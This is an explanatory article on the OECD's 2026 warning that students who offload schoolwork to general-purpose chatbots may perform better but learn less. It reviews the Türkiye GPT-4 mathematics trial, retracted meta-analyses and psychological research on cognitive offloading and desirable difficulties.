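# The OECD's January 2026 warning on school chatbots: cognitive offloading, mental effort and learning

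## The OECD's January 2026 warning and the steps of its argument

In January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, concluded that students who hand cognitive work to general-purpose chatbots often produce better work but may learn less, because they skip the effort that learning requires. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. Students have used them for schoolwork since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, largely outside their schools' control. The OECD drew on early experiments that tested whether chatbots improve what students learn or only the work they hand in.

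### The report and its authors

The OECD (2026) made this argument in *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, the latest volume in a series on technology in education. The volume came out on 19 January 2026, according to Courses.ie's *Exploring Effective Uses of Generative AI in Education* (2026), an Irish notice of a launch webinar. The OECD's *Launch of the 2026 Digital Education Outlook* (2026) lists a virtual launch on the morning of 20 January.

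Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, deputy head of the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, edited the volume and wrote its overview (chapter 1) with Quentin Vidal, an OECD analyst. Dragan Gašević of Monash University and Lixiang Yan of Tsinghua University wrote chapter 2, which covers skill development and assessment and reviews much of the research behind the warning. Gašević also co-authored the essay-revision experiment from which the term "metacognitive laziness" comes.

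Yuheng Li and Xiangen Hu wrote about AI tutors that teach by asking questions (chapter 3), and Sebastian Strauß and Nikol Rummel wrote about group work (chapter 4). Three chapters are about teachers. Mutlu Cukurova wrote about how teachers and AI can share tasks (chapter 7); Paraskevi Topali, Alejandro Ortega-Arranz and Inge Molenaar wrote about designing tools with teachers (chapter 8); and Ryan Baker and six colleagues wrote about AI teaching assistants (chapter 9). Zachary Pardos and Conrad Borchers covered administration (chapter 11), and Dominique Guellec and Vincent-Lancrin covered scientific research (chapter 13). The other four chapters are interviews with Ronald Beghetto, Seiji Isotani, Dorottya Demszky and Alina von Davier.

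The OECD published the volume under the responsibility of its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, who signed the editorial. The volume carries the usual notice that its opinions and arguments do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. The warning therefore comes from OECD staff and invited researchers, and does not commit member governments.

University researchers ran most of the experiments that the volume reviews. Many of these are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment they get. Researchers often express the result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations, the usual spread of scores:

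effect size = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.3 means that the average treated student would outscore about 62% of the comparison group. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal call effects below 0.2 small and those between 0.2 and 0.6 medium. Unlike an effect size, a percentage change in scores doesn't depend on how spread out the scores are. A fall from 30 points to 25 is 17% in any class.

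### General-purpose and educational tools

In the OECD overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal classify AI tools by whether they generate new content and by whether they are general-purpose, with education among their uses, or serve education only. The non-generative tools include translation software, which is general-purpose, and older intelligent tutoring systems, which are educational and choose exercises to suit each student. The generative tools include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and educational tools such as Khanmigo, a tutor from Khan Academy, and the Socratic Playground, a research system that teaches through questions.

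The same model can power both an ordinary chatbot and a tutor. Developers can fine-tune (partly retrain) a general-purpose model on educational material, or they can give it standing instructions, for example to give hints and withhold answers. In a trial in Türkiye, some students practised mathematics with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot and others with GPT-4 configured as a tutor.

A teacher can build a lesson around a general-purpose chatbot, even though it wasn't designed for teaching, so that students work towards a learning goal. The OECD calls this using it with a pedagogical purpose. The warning is about students using these chatbots without such a purpose, as they mostly do at home.

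### Why the OECD was concerned

Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal found no authoritative data comparing students' use of AI across countries, so the OECD overview relies on separate surveys. In Switzerland in 2024, about 8% of primary pupils said they used generative AI at least once a week, compared with 30% in lower secondary school and about half in general upper secondary school. In a national survey of about 16,000 students in Estonia, 74% of lower secondary and 90% of upper secondary students had used AI tools for their studies in 2024. In a German survey of more than 23,000 higher education students, 94% used AI in 2025, and 65% used it weekly or daily.

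In American surveys, between a quarter and a third of secondary students had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2023, and close to half of middle and high school students reported some use of AI tools in 2024. By 2025, 68% of 15- to 17-year-olds used chatbots. These surveys asked different questions of different age groups, and the 2025 figure was not limited to schoolwork, so they indicate that use rose but give only a rough idea of how fast.

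How students use the tools matters more to the warning than how many do, and here the main evidence is Vodafone Foundation's *AI in European Schools* (2025). The polling company Ipsos, according to Vodafone, questioned 7,000 children aged 12 to 17 in seven countries: Germany, Greece, Portugal, Romania, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. They said what they currently used AI for when learning outside school without a teacher's instruction, and could give several answers:

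- 56% obtained information
- 45% had terms and concepts explained to them
- 31% had AI provide complete solutions to tasks
- 29% used interactive content that adapted to them
- 20% had AI draw up a personal learning plan and track their progress

The 31% are students who ever use AI for complete solutions. The question did not measure how often they do so or whether they try the task themselves first.

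The Vodafone Foundation asked two separate questions about ChatGPT in this survey. It found that 48% of students frequently used ChatGPT outside school, and 47% frequently used it in school when a teacher told them to. In the OECD volume, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal instead write that 48% of the students had used ChatGPT, almost half of them on a teacher's instruction. Because the 47% is a share of all the students, teachers were directing far more use of ChatGPT than the OECD's wording implies.

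In the OECD overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal report that students in Estonia most often said they used AI to get better scores, make tasks easier and save time. They conclude that convenience and efficiency often matter more to students than deeper learning.

### How firmly the OECD stated the warning

The best-known form of the warning is on the OECD's web page for the volume, where the OECD wrote that offloading cognitive tasks to general-purpose chatbots carries a risk of "metacognitive laziness and disengagement that may deter skill acquisition in the long run". Metacognition is planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own thinking, and metacognitive laziness is leaving these to the AI. The OECD put the point differently in a blog post from the same month and in the volume's editorial, executive summary and overview.

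| Text | When the harm arises | What the harm is, and how certain |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial | Students rely too much on tools that give direct answers | Engagement "can" fall, and performance can rise without matching gains in learning |
| Executive summary | Students "depend too heavily" on generative AI | Metacognitive engagement "drops" |
| Overview | Students use general-purpose chatbots | A proportion of them "may take shortcuts" and avoid the effort that durable learning needs |
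| Web page | Students offload cognitive tasks to general-purpose chatbots | A risk of laziness and disengagement, which "may deter" the gaining of skills |
| Blog post | AI removes the struggle that learning needs | This "can diminish" stamina, deep reading, attention and perseverance |

The overview is the most cautious of the five. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal limit the claim to some students and point out that most current results come from very short interventions, with little evidence on continuous use over longer periods. The phrase "in the long run" on the web page therefore goes beyond most of the evidence they had. The blog post lists the most harms, and several of them, such as the loss of deep reading, involve habits that take years to form.

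The strength of the OECD's claims varies even within its web page. The OECD writes there that general-purpose tools "do not necessarily" lead to learning, which allows that they sometimes do. But a few lines earlier it states without exception that outsourcing tasks without pedagogical guidance "simply enhances performance with no real learning gains". The OECD also describes exam results differently in different places. According to the web page, the advantage of students who had used chatbots disappears in exams and sometimes reverses, while according to the OECD blog post, their exam performance "got worse".

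The claims for educational tools vary in the same way. On the web page, these tools "tend to show sustained improvements in learning". In the blog post, they "show more promise". According to the overview, the evidence for them is limited, and many of the studies were too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. The volume's editor, Vincent-Lancrin (2026), kept to the cautious version in *Using Generative AI in Education*, a lecture in Hong Kong in May 2026, summarising the finding as general-purpose tools "may NOT lead to learning despite enhanced student performance".

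### What the press made of it

The day after publication, the German news agency dpa reported that AI could help children get better results but might in the end hinder learning and "lead to laziness and disinterest". India's Sunday Guardian, for example, ran the story as *Better results, less learning* (2026). Further down, the story quoted the OECD's sentence in full, so readers could compare it with dpa's summary.

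The paraphrase changed three things. It dropped "metacognitive", so a description of how students work became a criticism of their character. A student can spend a whole evening prompting a chatbot and still leave all the planning and checking to it. The paraphrase also replaced disengagement, a lack of active mental involvement in a task, with disinterest, a lack of motivation, which researchers measure separately. Finally, it widened "general-purpose chatbots" to AI as a whole, though dpa restored the distinction later in the story.

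Editors then wrote their own headlines. In the United States, GovTech ran the story as *OECD: Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less*, dropping the "may". In March, The Star in Malaysia reprinted it under a headline that began *AI chatbots can improve student performance* (2026) and added that chatbots "may cause them to be inefficient". This is odd, because students gave efficiency as one of their reasons for using chatbots. *GenAI Does Not Automatically Lead to Learning* (2026), in the Australian magazine Education Today, follows the OECD's web page closely except for its opening line, which calls "intellectual laziness" the big risk of generative AI.

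Some of the distortion began with the OECD. In his editorial, Cormann reported that students in the Türkiye trial did 17% worse once they lost access to GPT-4, but did not say that this applied only to those who had used the ordinary chatbot. Atagün, in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, a report for the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, likewise attributed a drop of up to 17% to students who had used AI, without separating users of the ordinary chatbot from the other AI users.

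Irish broadcaster RTÉ's report, *Warning over uncritical AI use in education*, stayed closer to the original. It reports the OECD's warning that uncritical use of AI "could inadvertently undermine" critical thinking, and it quotes Gašević and Yan's phrase "mirage of false mastery", their term for good AI-assisted work that hides weak skills.

### The argument in six premises

The OECD's case is spread over the overview, chapter 2, the web page and the blog post. Put in order, it has six premises.

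1. General-purpose chatbots raise students' performance, that is, the quality of their work while the help is available.
2. Students use chatbots to avoid cognitive work. This is a form of cognitive offloading, the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. The overview's authors attribute it to a proportion of students, not to all of them.
3. Avoiding the work lowers students' mental effort and engagement. They think less about the subject, and they also plan, monitor and evaluate less, which is where metacognitive laziness comes in.
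4. Less effort means less learning, where learning is a lasting gain in knowledge or skill that students can show later without the help. The OECD relies here on the idea of productive struggle: effort on a problem that is hard for the learner but produces learning.
5. When students do this again and again, the losses add up and harm their skills in the long run.
6. Tools designed for learning avoid the harm, and so do general-purpose chatbots that students use with a pedagogical purpose, because both keep the student doing the work. They can provide scaffolding, support that the tool or teacher withdraws step by step as the learner becomes able to do without it.

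Better schoolwork does no harm by itself, but it matters to the argument because it conceals a lack of learning. A teacher who sees a good essay has no reason to suspect that its writer learned little, and the writer may not suspect it either.

The claims about avoided work and lost effort, in the middle of the list, provide the explanation, but exam marks alone cannot establish them. Suppose students who practised with a chatbot do worse in a later exam. They may have put in less effort, but they may also have copied wrong answers, or finished early and practised for less time. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to observe students while they work, for instance by recording what they type, what they ask and whether they check the replies. Testing the claim about long-run skill requires evidence from students who use chatbots for months or years.

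The claim about educational tools supports the OECD's advice that governments encourage their development. It also provides a way to test the explanation. If students learn less with a chatbot that supplies answers, but not with the same model configured to withhold them, the likely cause is the work they skipped rather than AI itself.

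## Why better schoolwork does not show that a student has learned

The OECD's argument assumes that a student can hand in better work without having learned more. Psychologists established long before chatbots that this happens. They also found that people can learn a great deal while their work shows no improvement. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the experiments, most of which compared different ways of practising.

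### Performance and learning

Soderstrom and Bjork define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support "long-term retention and transfer". Pan and Bjork (2020) explain that retention means keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years. Transfer means applying them wherever they are relevant, including in situations unlike the lesson. Performance is what a teacher or researcher can observe during practice or right after it, and it can rise or fall for temporary reasons such as tiredness.

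A student who solves ten equations on Monday with a worked example on the desk has performed well. Whether they have learned depends on what they can do later, such as solve an equation in June or recognize that a physics problem requires one.

Researchers first observed learning without visible performance in rats. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that found no food at the end kept making errors. On day 11 the experimenters began to feed one of these groups, and its errors dropped at once to about the level of rats fed from the start, because the group had been learning the maze all along.

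Some kinds of practice teach more even though they look less effective. Suppose a swimmer has an hour to work on three strokes. She can swim each stroke for 20 minutes, or swim each for 10 minutes and then repeat the cycle. The longer blocks usually bring faster improvement within the hour, but according to Soderstrom and Bjork, she can expect to retain more if she returns to each stroke. In 1978, Baddeley and Longman studied a similar choice for the British Postal Service, whose workers had to learn to type the new postcodes. Workers who spread their practice over more days learned the keystrokes more effectively than those who practised for several hours a day.

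In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation based on two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how well established the memory is, and retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. A student who has just read a solution can reproduce it easily because its retrieval strength is high, but its storage strength may be low, and it may soon become hard to recall.

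Performance with a chatbot can be an even poorer guide to learning than performance was in these experiments, because the chatbot may have done some of the student's work, whereas the swimmer swims every length herself whichever schedule she chooses.

### The mathematics trial in Türkiye

The experiment the OECD relies on most took place in a large high school in Türkiye in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, in about fifty classes. They assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, so students' groups were determined by chance. The main analysis covered 839 students and excluded the honours classes, which the school doesn't fill at random.

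Each class had four 90-minute sessions (six, according to the OECD overview), which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, which was the only part where the three groups differed. Finally, everyone took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem was based on the same idea as a practice problem. Practice and exam marks both counted towards grades, so students had a reason to do well in both.

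The groups practised as follows:

- The control group used the textbook and course notes, without laptops.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's model GPT-4. Its hidden instructions contained the problem and asked GPT-4 to act as a tutor, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same model and the same chat window with much longer instructions. These included the correct solution, common mistakes and advice from teachers on how to respond to them. They told GPT-4 to give hints and never the full solution.

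One grade 11 problem asked for the line that passes through the point (−2, 3) and runs parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically give a complete solution. GPT Tutor would ask what the student had done so far and, if the student hadn't started, what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, GPT Tutor would warn that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3. It would confirm the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but if the student had reached it alone, it would ask them to explain how.

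Independent graders marked the work. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the average scores were:

| Group | Practice score | Compared with control | Exam score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +13.7 points (48%) | 26.7 | −5.4 points (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +36.1 points (127%) | 31.7 | −0.4 points (1%) |

Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus that group's estimated difference from the control group. Bastani and colleagues adjusted these estimates for earlier grades, teacher, grader, year group and session. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (PNAS, 2025), has the same headline percentages.

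"17% worse" means about 5 points lower out of 100, and the percentage looks large because the control group scored only 32. As an effect size, the loss is 0.19 standard deviations, just inside the range that the OECD overview calls small. The data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 1 point to 10. Before the trial, Bastani and colleagues had registered a simpler analysis that compared the groups' unadjusted averages. It put the loss at 3.5 points, or 11%. Their other checks gave losses of between 4 and 7 points. The evidence that GPT Base students did worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did 17% worse.

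GPT Tutor students scored 36 points higher than the control group in practice, more than twice the control group's score, but did about the same in the exam. This is the clearest case in the trial of better performance without more learning. Part of the reason may be that the tutor confirmed correct answers, so students could check an answer before handing it in. By the fourth session, their most common opening message was an attempted answer.

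Cormann left out that only GPT Base students did worse, which undercut the point of his own editorial in the OECD volume that design decides whether generative AI undermines learning. In chapter 2, Gašević and Yan correctly link the loss to the standard chatbot. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal also report the two groups separately in the overview, but they are more critical of the tutor. They expect an effective educational tool to increase learning, and take the tutor's result as a hint that some tools developers call educational may not do so.

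### Why the GPT Base students did worse

GPT-4 made many mistakes in 2023, so it might have taught students wrong methods. To check, Bastani and colleagues gave GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made a calculation error 8% of the time.

GPT-4's wrong methods sharply lowered students' scores on practice problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems, where scores should also have fallen if the methods had misled students. Its calculation errors lowered practice scores about as much, even though students could have caught them more easily. Bastani and colleagues concluded that many students were copying answers without working through them.

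The chat records fit this explanation. In the first session, 38% of GPT Base students' opening messages only repeated the problem, and another 29% were requests for the answer. The share of requests for the answer had risen to 36% by the fourth session. Students sent far fewer messages to GPT Base than to GPT Tutor.

Wrong answers may still have done some harm. Calculation errors were associated with slightly lower marks on the matching exam problems, although the evidence was weak. Comparing the two chatbots cannot separate this harm from the harm of copying, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Testing a chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them to students would show how much of the harm came from copying alone.

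The school was also unusual. About three-quarters of the students had two parents with a college degree, and 62% had private tutors. Students with less help outside school might lose more from skipping practice, or gain more from a chatbot's explanations.

Students took the exam straight after practice, on problems much like those they had just seen, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition even this exam measured performance. It came much closer to measuring learning than the practice scores did, because students had to produce the answers alone. But Bastani and colleagues did not test them again weeks later, when the 5-point gap might have widened, or closed as the control group forgot what it had practised.

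### What students believed they had learned

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned in the session and how well they thought they had done. GPT Base students rated both about as highly as the control group did, although their exam scores were lower. GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than control students rated theirs, although the two groups' scores were almost the same. GPT Tutor students also found the practice more useful.

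The researchers then asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up for help from AI. Students who had practised with a chatbot offered more than the control group, whether or not it had helped them learn. GPT Base students offered about two minutes more, and GPT Tutor students nearly four minutes more.

The students' mistake was reasonable. Bjork (1999) pointed out that the problems we can solve are usually a reliable guide to how well prepared we are, but can mislead us during training. A page of correct answers is normally good evidence that a student has understood the topic. If the chatbot produced the answers, nothing on the page shows this, and the student has no reason to practise differently next time.

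A teacher who looked only at the practice marks would also have wrongly thought that the weaker students were catching up. GPT Base helped students with lower earlier grades most, and both chatbots narrowed the differences between students during practice. In the exam, the differences were about as wide as in the control group.

### Why pooled studies can show large benefits

Two meta-analyses, which average the results of many earlier studies, seem to contradict the Türkiye trial. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved student learning. Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and in May 2025 reported "large positive" effects on student performance, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

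The Türkiye trial could have supplied a meta-analysis with evidence for either side, depending on which scores went into the average. The practice scores give effect sizes of 0.48 for GPT Base and 1.26 for GPT Tutor, while the exam scores for the same students give −0.19 and −0.01. When a meta-analysis mixes work done with ChatGPT and tests taken without it, the average is therefore hard to interpret, and adding more studies does not fix this.

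Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, found that studies in this literature often use outcome measures with unclear links to durable learning. The studies also often described loosely what students did with ChatGPT, and compared them with groups that were poorly matched or poorly described. Weidlich and colleagues used the meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues as an example to revisit an old debate about educational media. If the class with ChatGPT also gets new exercises or more feedback, the experiment cannot show whether its higher scores come from ChatGPT or from the teaching. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, looked for the same problem in the studies behind both meta-analyses.

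Weidlich and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet confidently credit ChatGPT with the gains, and that the pooled averages might be either too high or too low, so their criticism does not show that ChatGPT is useless for learning. In chapter 2 of the OECD volume, Gašević and Yan make the same criticism about confusing learning with performance, citing Weidlich's work. Gašević co-wrote both texts, so they are not independent judgements.

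Researchers and journals tend to publish striking results and not disappointing ones, which inflates the average effect in a meta-analysis like Wang and Fan's. A reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, corrected for this and found no evidence of an effect on learning performance, students' perceptions of their learning or higher-order thinking. The reanalysis removes the support for a large effect, but it does not show that ChatGPT has no effect.

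The publisher, Springer Nature, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. By then it had been cited widely in support of chatbots in education and had advised governments to consider policies promoting ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools, as Government Technology reported. According to the *Retraction Note*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic first raised concerns about discrepancies in the analysis. The editor no longer had confidence in the paper's conclusions, and the authors did not respond to correspondence about the retraction. The stated reason was the reliability of the analysis, which is a separate matter from whether the pooled studies measured learning.

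Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh thought the paper was premature, the university reported in *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). The paper came out only two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, which left little time to run careful experiments and even less to pool their results.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a later meta-analysis, found no statistically significant difference in effects between studies that used different assessment tools, or between short and long interventions. The finding on assessment tools appears to count against the idea that the choice of test explains the large benefits, but it is a serious objection only if the comparison separated tests taken with AI from tests taken without it. If the tests were grouped by other features, each group could contain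 both kinds, and averaging would then hide the difference between them.

### If AI is always at hand

One could object that an exam without AI measures the wrong thing, because adults do most of their work with tools. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic and that typing reduced the need for handwriting. If students will always have a chatbot, their practice scores with AI could better predict what they will be able to do than an exam without it.

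People who raise this objection accept that GPT Base students could do less on their own, and question whether that matters. For some skills it probably doesn't matter much. But according to Bastani and colleagues, a chatbot can take over a much broader range of intellectual work than a calculator can and, unlike a calculator, often gives wrong answers, so users need to know enough to check it. They compare this to flying, where the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they would keep the skills to take over when it fails.

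Students in 2023 clearly needed to check a chatbot's answers. GPT Base students could use GPT-4 in practice but scored only 42 out of 100, because they copied so many of its mistakes. But this reply becomes weaker as chatbots improve. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that on problems GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base students would have gained about 36 points over the control group, as much as GPT Tutor students did. Chatbots now make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did then, so a student who copies from one will usually copy a correct answer.

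The OECD's reply depends less on how often chatbots are wrong. In the OECD overview, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal argue that reasoning, critical thinking and judgement remain crucial to young people's education. They accept that graduates' job prospects in some fields, such as programming, depend on using AI, but hold that a programmer must still understand the core concepts. Gašević and Yan likewise want schools to develop students' own skills alongside the ability to work with AI.

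On its web page, the OECD says students should develop independent thinking and foundational skills first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose chatbots. The OECD therefore wants students to learn to work well with chatbots, but only as the last step. A closed-book exam checks whether students have the foundations.

The case for this order is strongest where later topics build on earlier ones. A student who has never understood slope will have trouble with calculus, and may not know what to ask a chatbot about it. The case is weaker for skills that later topics don't depend on and that a machine performs reliably. The OECD's general advice does not distinguish between these two kinds of skill, so teachers would have to do so subject by subject.

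The Türkiye trial cannot show whether students need their own knowledge to use AI well, because nobody had a chatbot in the exam. A fairer way to test the objection would be to give all the groups the same chatbot some weeks later and set them problems of a kind they had not practised. If the former GPT Base students then did as well as the control group, their lower scores in the closed-book exam would matter less for their later work. If they did worse, always having AI would not make up for what they had failed to learn.

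## What cognitive offloading is and when it harms learning

When students produce better work but learn less, the OECD blames cognitive offloading. Psychologists had studied how people offload to notes, cameras and search engines before students had chatbots. People in those studies usually remembered less of what they had offloaded, but the loss varied with the circumstances, and offloading sometimes freed them to do better at something else.

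### What counts as offloading

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as physical action that changes what a task requires of the mind "so as to reduce cognitive demand". Most researchers use this definition. People offload when they tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture or set a phone reminder for an appointment. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) also includes counting on the fingers. Typing a question into a chatbot fits the definition too.

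Offloading differs from cheating, which means breaking a rule about how students may do their work. A student who uses a chatbot with the teacher's permission is offloading but not cheating. Cheating doesn't always involve offloading either, as when a student memorises a stolen answer sheet. Permission makes no difference to learning, because a student who has a chatbot solve an equation misses the same practice whether or not the teacher allows it.

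A student can also get help without offloading much. When GPT Tutor in the Türkiye trial asked students what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, the students still had to do the thinking. Help becomes offloading when it replaces mental work the student would otherwise have done.

Dividing work with another person is harder to separate from offloading. *The Cognitive Architecture of Digital Externalization* (Skulmowski, 2023) explains that Risko and Gilbert count relying on each other's memories as offloading, as when one partner keeps track of the birthdays and the other of the bills. But if two students split a project, one of them still practises the statistics, whereas neither does if they give that part to a chatbot.

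### Why people offload

People offload more when the material is difficult, according to Skulmowski's review. They also offload more when their working memory, the limited store of information a person can hold and use at any moment, is small, or when they merely believe it is. Boldt and Gilbert, for example, found that people with less confidence in their memory offloaded more. People make more effort to remember information they value.

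Experiments with reminders show that misjudgement is only part of the explanation. Participants choose whether to earn 10 points for each instruction they remember unaided or fewer points for each one they remember with reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of the instructions unaided earns an average of 5.5 points per instruction. If reminders always work, this person should use them only when they earn more than 5.5 points per instruction that way. People tend to choose reminders more often than they should, partly because they underestimate their memory. But a group that overestimated its memory also chose reminders too often, and paying people for good results reduced the excess without removing it. People seem to be avoiding mental effort as well.

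*Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, a 2022 review, reports that people also offload more when a tool responds quickly and takes few steps to use, as a chatbot does.

Students, especially those who doubt their own ability, are therefore most likely to hand over the tasks they find hardest, which are often the ones they most need to practise.

### Why mental work produces learning

People remember information better after recalling it than after rereading it. Psychologists call this retrieval practice or the testing effect. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites two meta-analyses in which the average benefit was 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations.

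People also remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Someone who sees "hot – c_ld" and fills in the missing letter is more likely to remember "cold" than someone who reads the whole word. Slamecka and Graf described the effect in 1978, and a later meta-analysis of 86 studies found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

Just trying to answer a question before looking it up can help students learn. Giebl and colleagues, whose work Skulmowski reviews, found that people who thought about a trivia question before searching online remembered the answer better than people who searched immediately. An attempt also gives students something to compare with the correct answer, so they can see and correct their mistakes.

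Robert Bjork called such conditions desirable difficulties because they can make practice harder and performance worse but improve what people retain. The spaced practice of the British postal workers is another example. According to *A Special Issue Introduction*, a 2026 overview of cognitive psychology in education, answering a question often involves deeper processing than looking at the material again.

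It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from effort itself. Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. In all four experiments, pupils widened more when people generated words than when they read them, and the extra effort explained part of the memory benefit. But the paper also cites a meta-analysis in which harder generation tasks brought no larger benefit. In an older experiment, some participants judged whether a given word rhymed with another or fitted a sentence, while others produced such a word themselves. Those who produced the word remembered more, although both tasks required thought.

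Hard work therefore helps students learn only when it goes into what they are trying to learn. A student who spends an hour formatting references for a history essay works hard without practising any history.

### What people remember after offloading

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff tested whether people remember less of what they offload. In each of three experiments, 172 participants copied patterns of pictures on a tablet by dragging each picture into place. They could see the original or their copy, but not both at once. They could memorise several pictures at a time, or offload by looking back at the original more often.

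In the first experiment, half the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the original. Participants who didn't have to wait looked back more often (3.6 times per pattern, compared with 2.3) and finished each pattern about six seconds sooner, not counting the waits. But in a surprise test later in the session, they put an average of 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait.

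The third experiment removed the waits. Grinschgl and colleagues made half the participants copy one picture at a time, so that they had to look back for every picture, and let the others choose. They also told half of each group that a memory test would follow. The average numbers of pictures in the right place, out of 12, were:

| How participants copied | Not told of the test | Told of the test |
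|---|---|---|
| As they chose | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| One picture at a time | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Looking back for every picture greatly harmed memory when people had no reason to remember the pictures, and harmed it much less when they did. Participants who knew about the test spent longer on each pattern (about 45 seconds, compared with 35, among those copying one picture at a time) and probably used the extra time to memorise. But knowing about a test may not be enough in school. Students in the Türkiye trial took an exam after every practice session, and many still copied the chatbot's answers.

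The best-known research on this subject is a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow and colleagues. They found that when people expected to be able to look up information later, they remembered less of it but were better at remembering where to find it. Journalists and researchers often call this the Google effect.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found the memory effect again, but only if a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. In the 2023 paper *Internet use, users, and cognition*, people again recalled trivia better when they believed the computer had erased it. Telling them to remember it made no clear difference, unlike in the picture experiment.

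The failed replications concern a different experiment in the 2011 paper. Sparrow and colleagues reported that, after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if they were already thinking of the internet. A large replication project found no such effect in 2018, and Sparrow objected to its design. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence*, changed the design in response and still found no effect. His results were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. These failures cast doubt on whether hard questions make people think of the internet, but not on the finding that people remember saved information less well.

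Photographs can have a similar effect. In *The cost of saving*, Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025) showed students works of art and later asked them to pick each one out from three similar images. Students recognised 76% of the works they had only looked at, 63% of those they had photographed and 54% of those they had captured in a screenshot. Taking a screenshot was simpler than taking a photograph, so distraction alone is unlikely to explain the loss.

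Offloading can also free attention for another task. In an experiment by Runge and colleagues that Skulmowski describes, people solved arithmetic problems better if they could store a list of words they were supposed to learn. Storing the words would therefore be useful in an arithmetic lesson, but not in a lesson meant to teach those words.

All these experiments tested memory for pictures, words or facts, but students also use chatbots for tasks that require skills, such as solving equations and building arguments. The Türkiye trial is more relevant to those tasks.

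### When less effort helps

Many educational psychologists argue that teachers should often reduce the effort a task requires, especially for beginners. They rely on John Sweller's cognitive load theory, according to which people learn poorly when a task overloads their working memory. Sweller co-wrote the review by Chen and colleagues, which uses the theory to explain why desirable difficulties sometimes fail.

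Chen and colleagues consider how many pieces of information a learner must keep in mind at once. A student learning the word for "cat" in a foreign language has one new piece to handle. A beginner solving 2x + 5 = 3 may have more than a dozen, including the symbols and the relations between them. An expert recognises the equation and its solution as a single familiar unit.

Beginners who don't know a method for solving a problem have to try steps and see whether they work. This can take up so much working memory that they learn little about the method, even if they find the answer. A worked example shows a problem with every step of its solution, so beginners don't have to search for the steps themselves.

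In two experiments that Chen and colleagues review, primary school pupils learned to read a bus timetable. Pupils who only studied worked examples did better than those who also solved problems. In a third experiment, solving problems gave no advantage on a test a week later. In another study, students learned to find faults in electrical circuits. The two methods gave similar results at first, but the students who had only studied examples did better on a later test.

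This is a serious objection to the OECD's reliance on struggle, because much of the research on the generation effect used simple material such as word pairs, while a lot of schoolwork is more like the equation. But the theory also has a weakness. Researchers have to estimate how many pieces a learner must handle, which depends on what the learner already knows, so they can easily explain a surprising result afterwards by calling the material complex.

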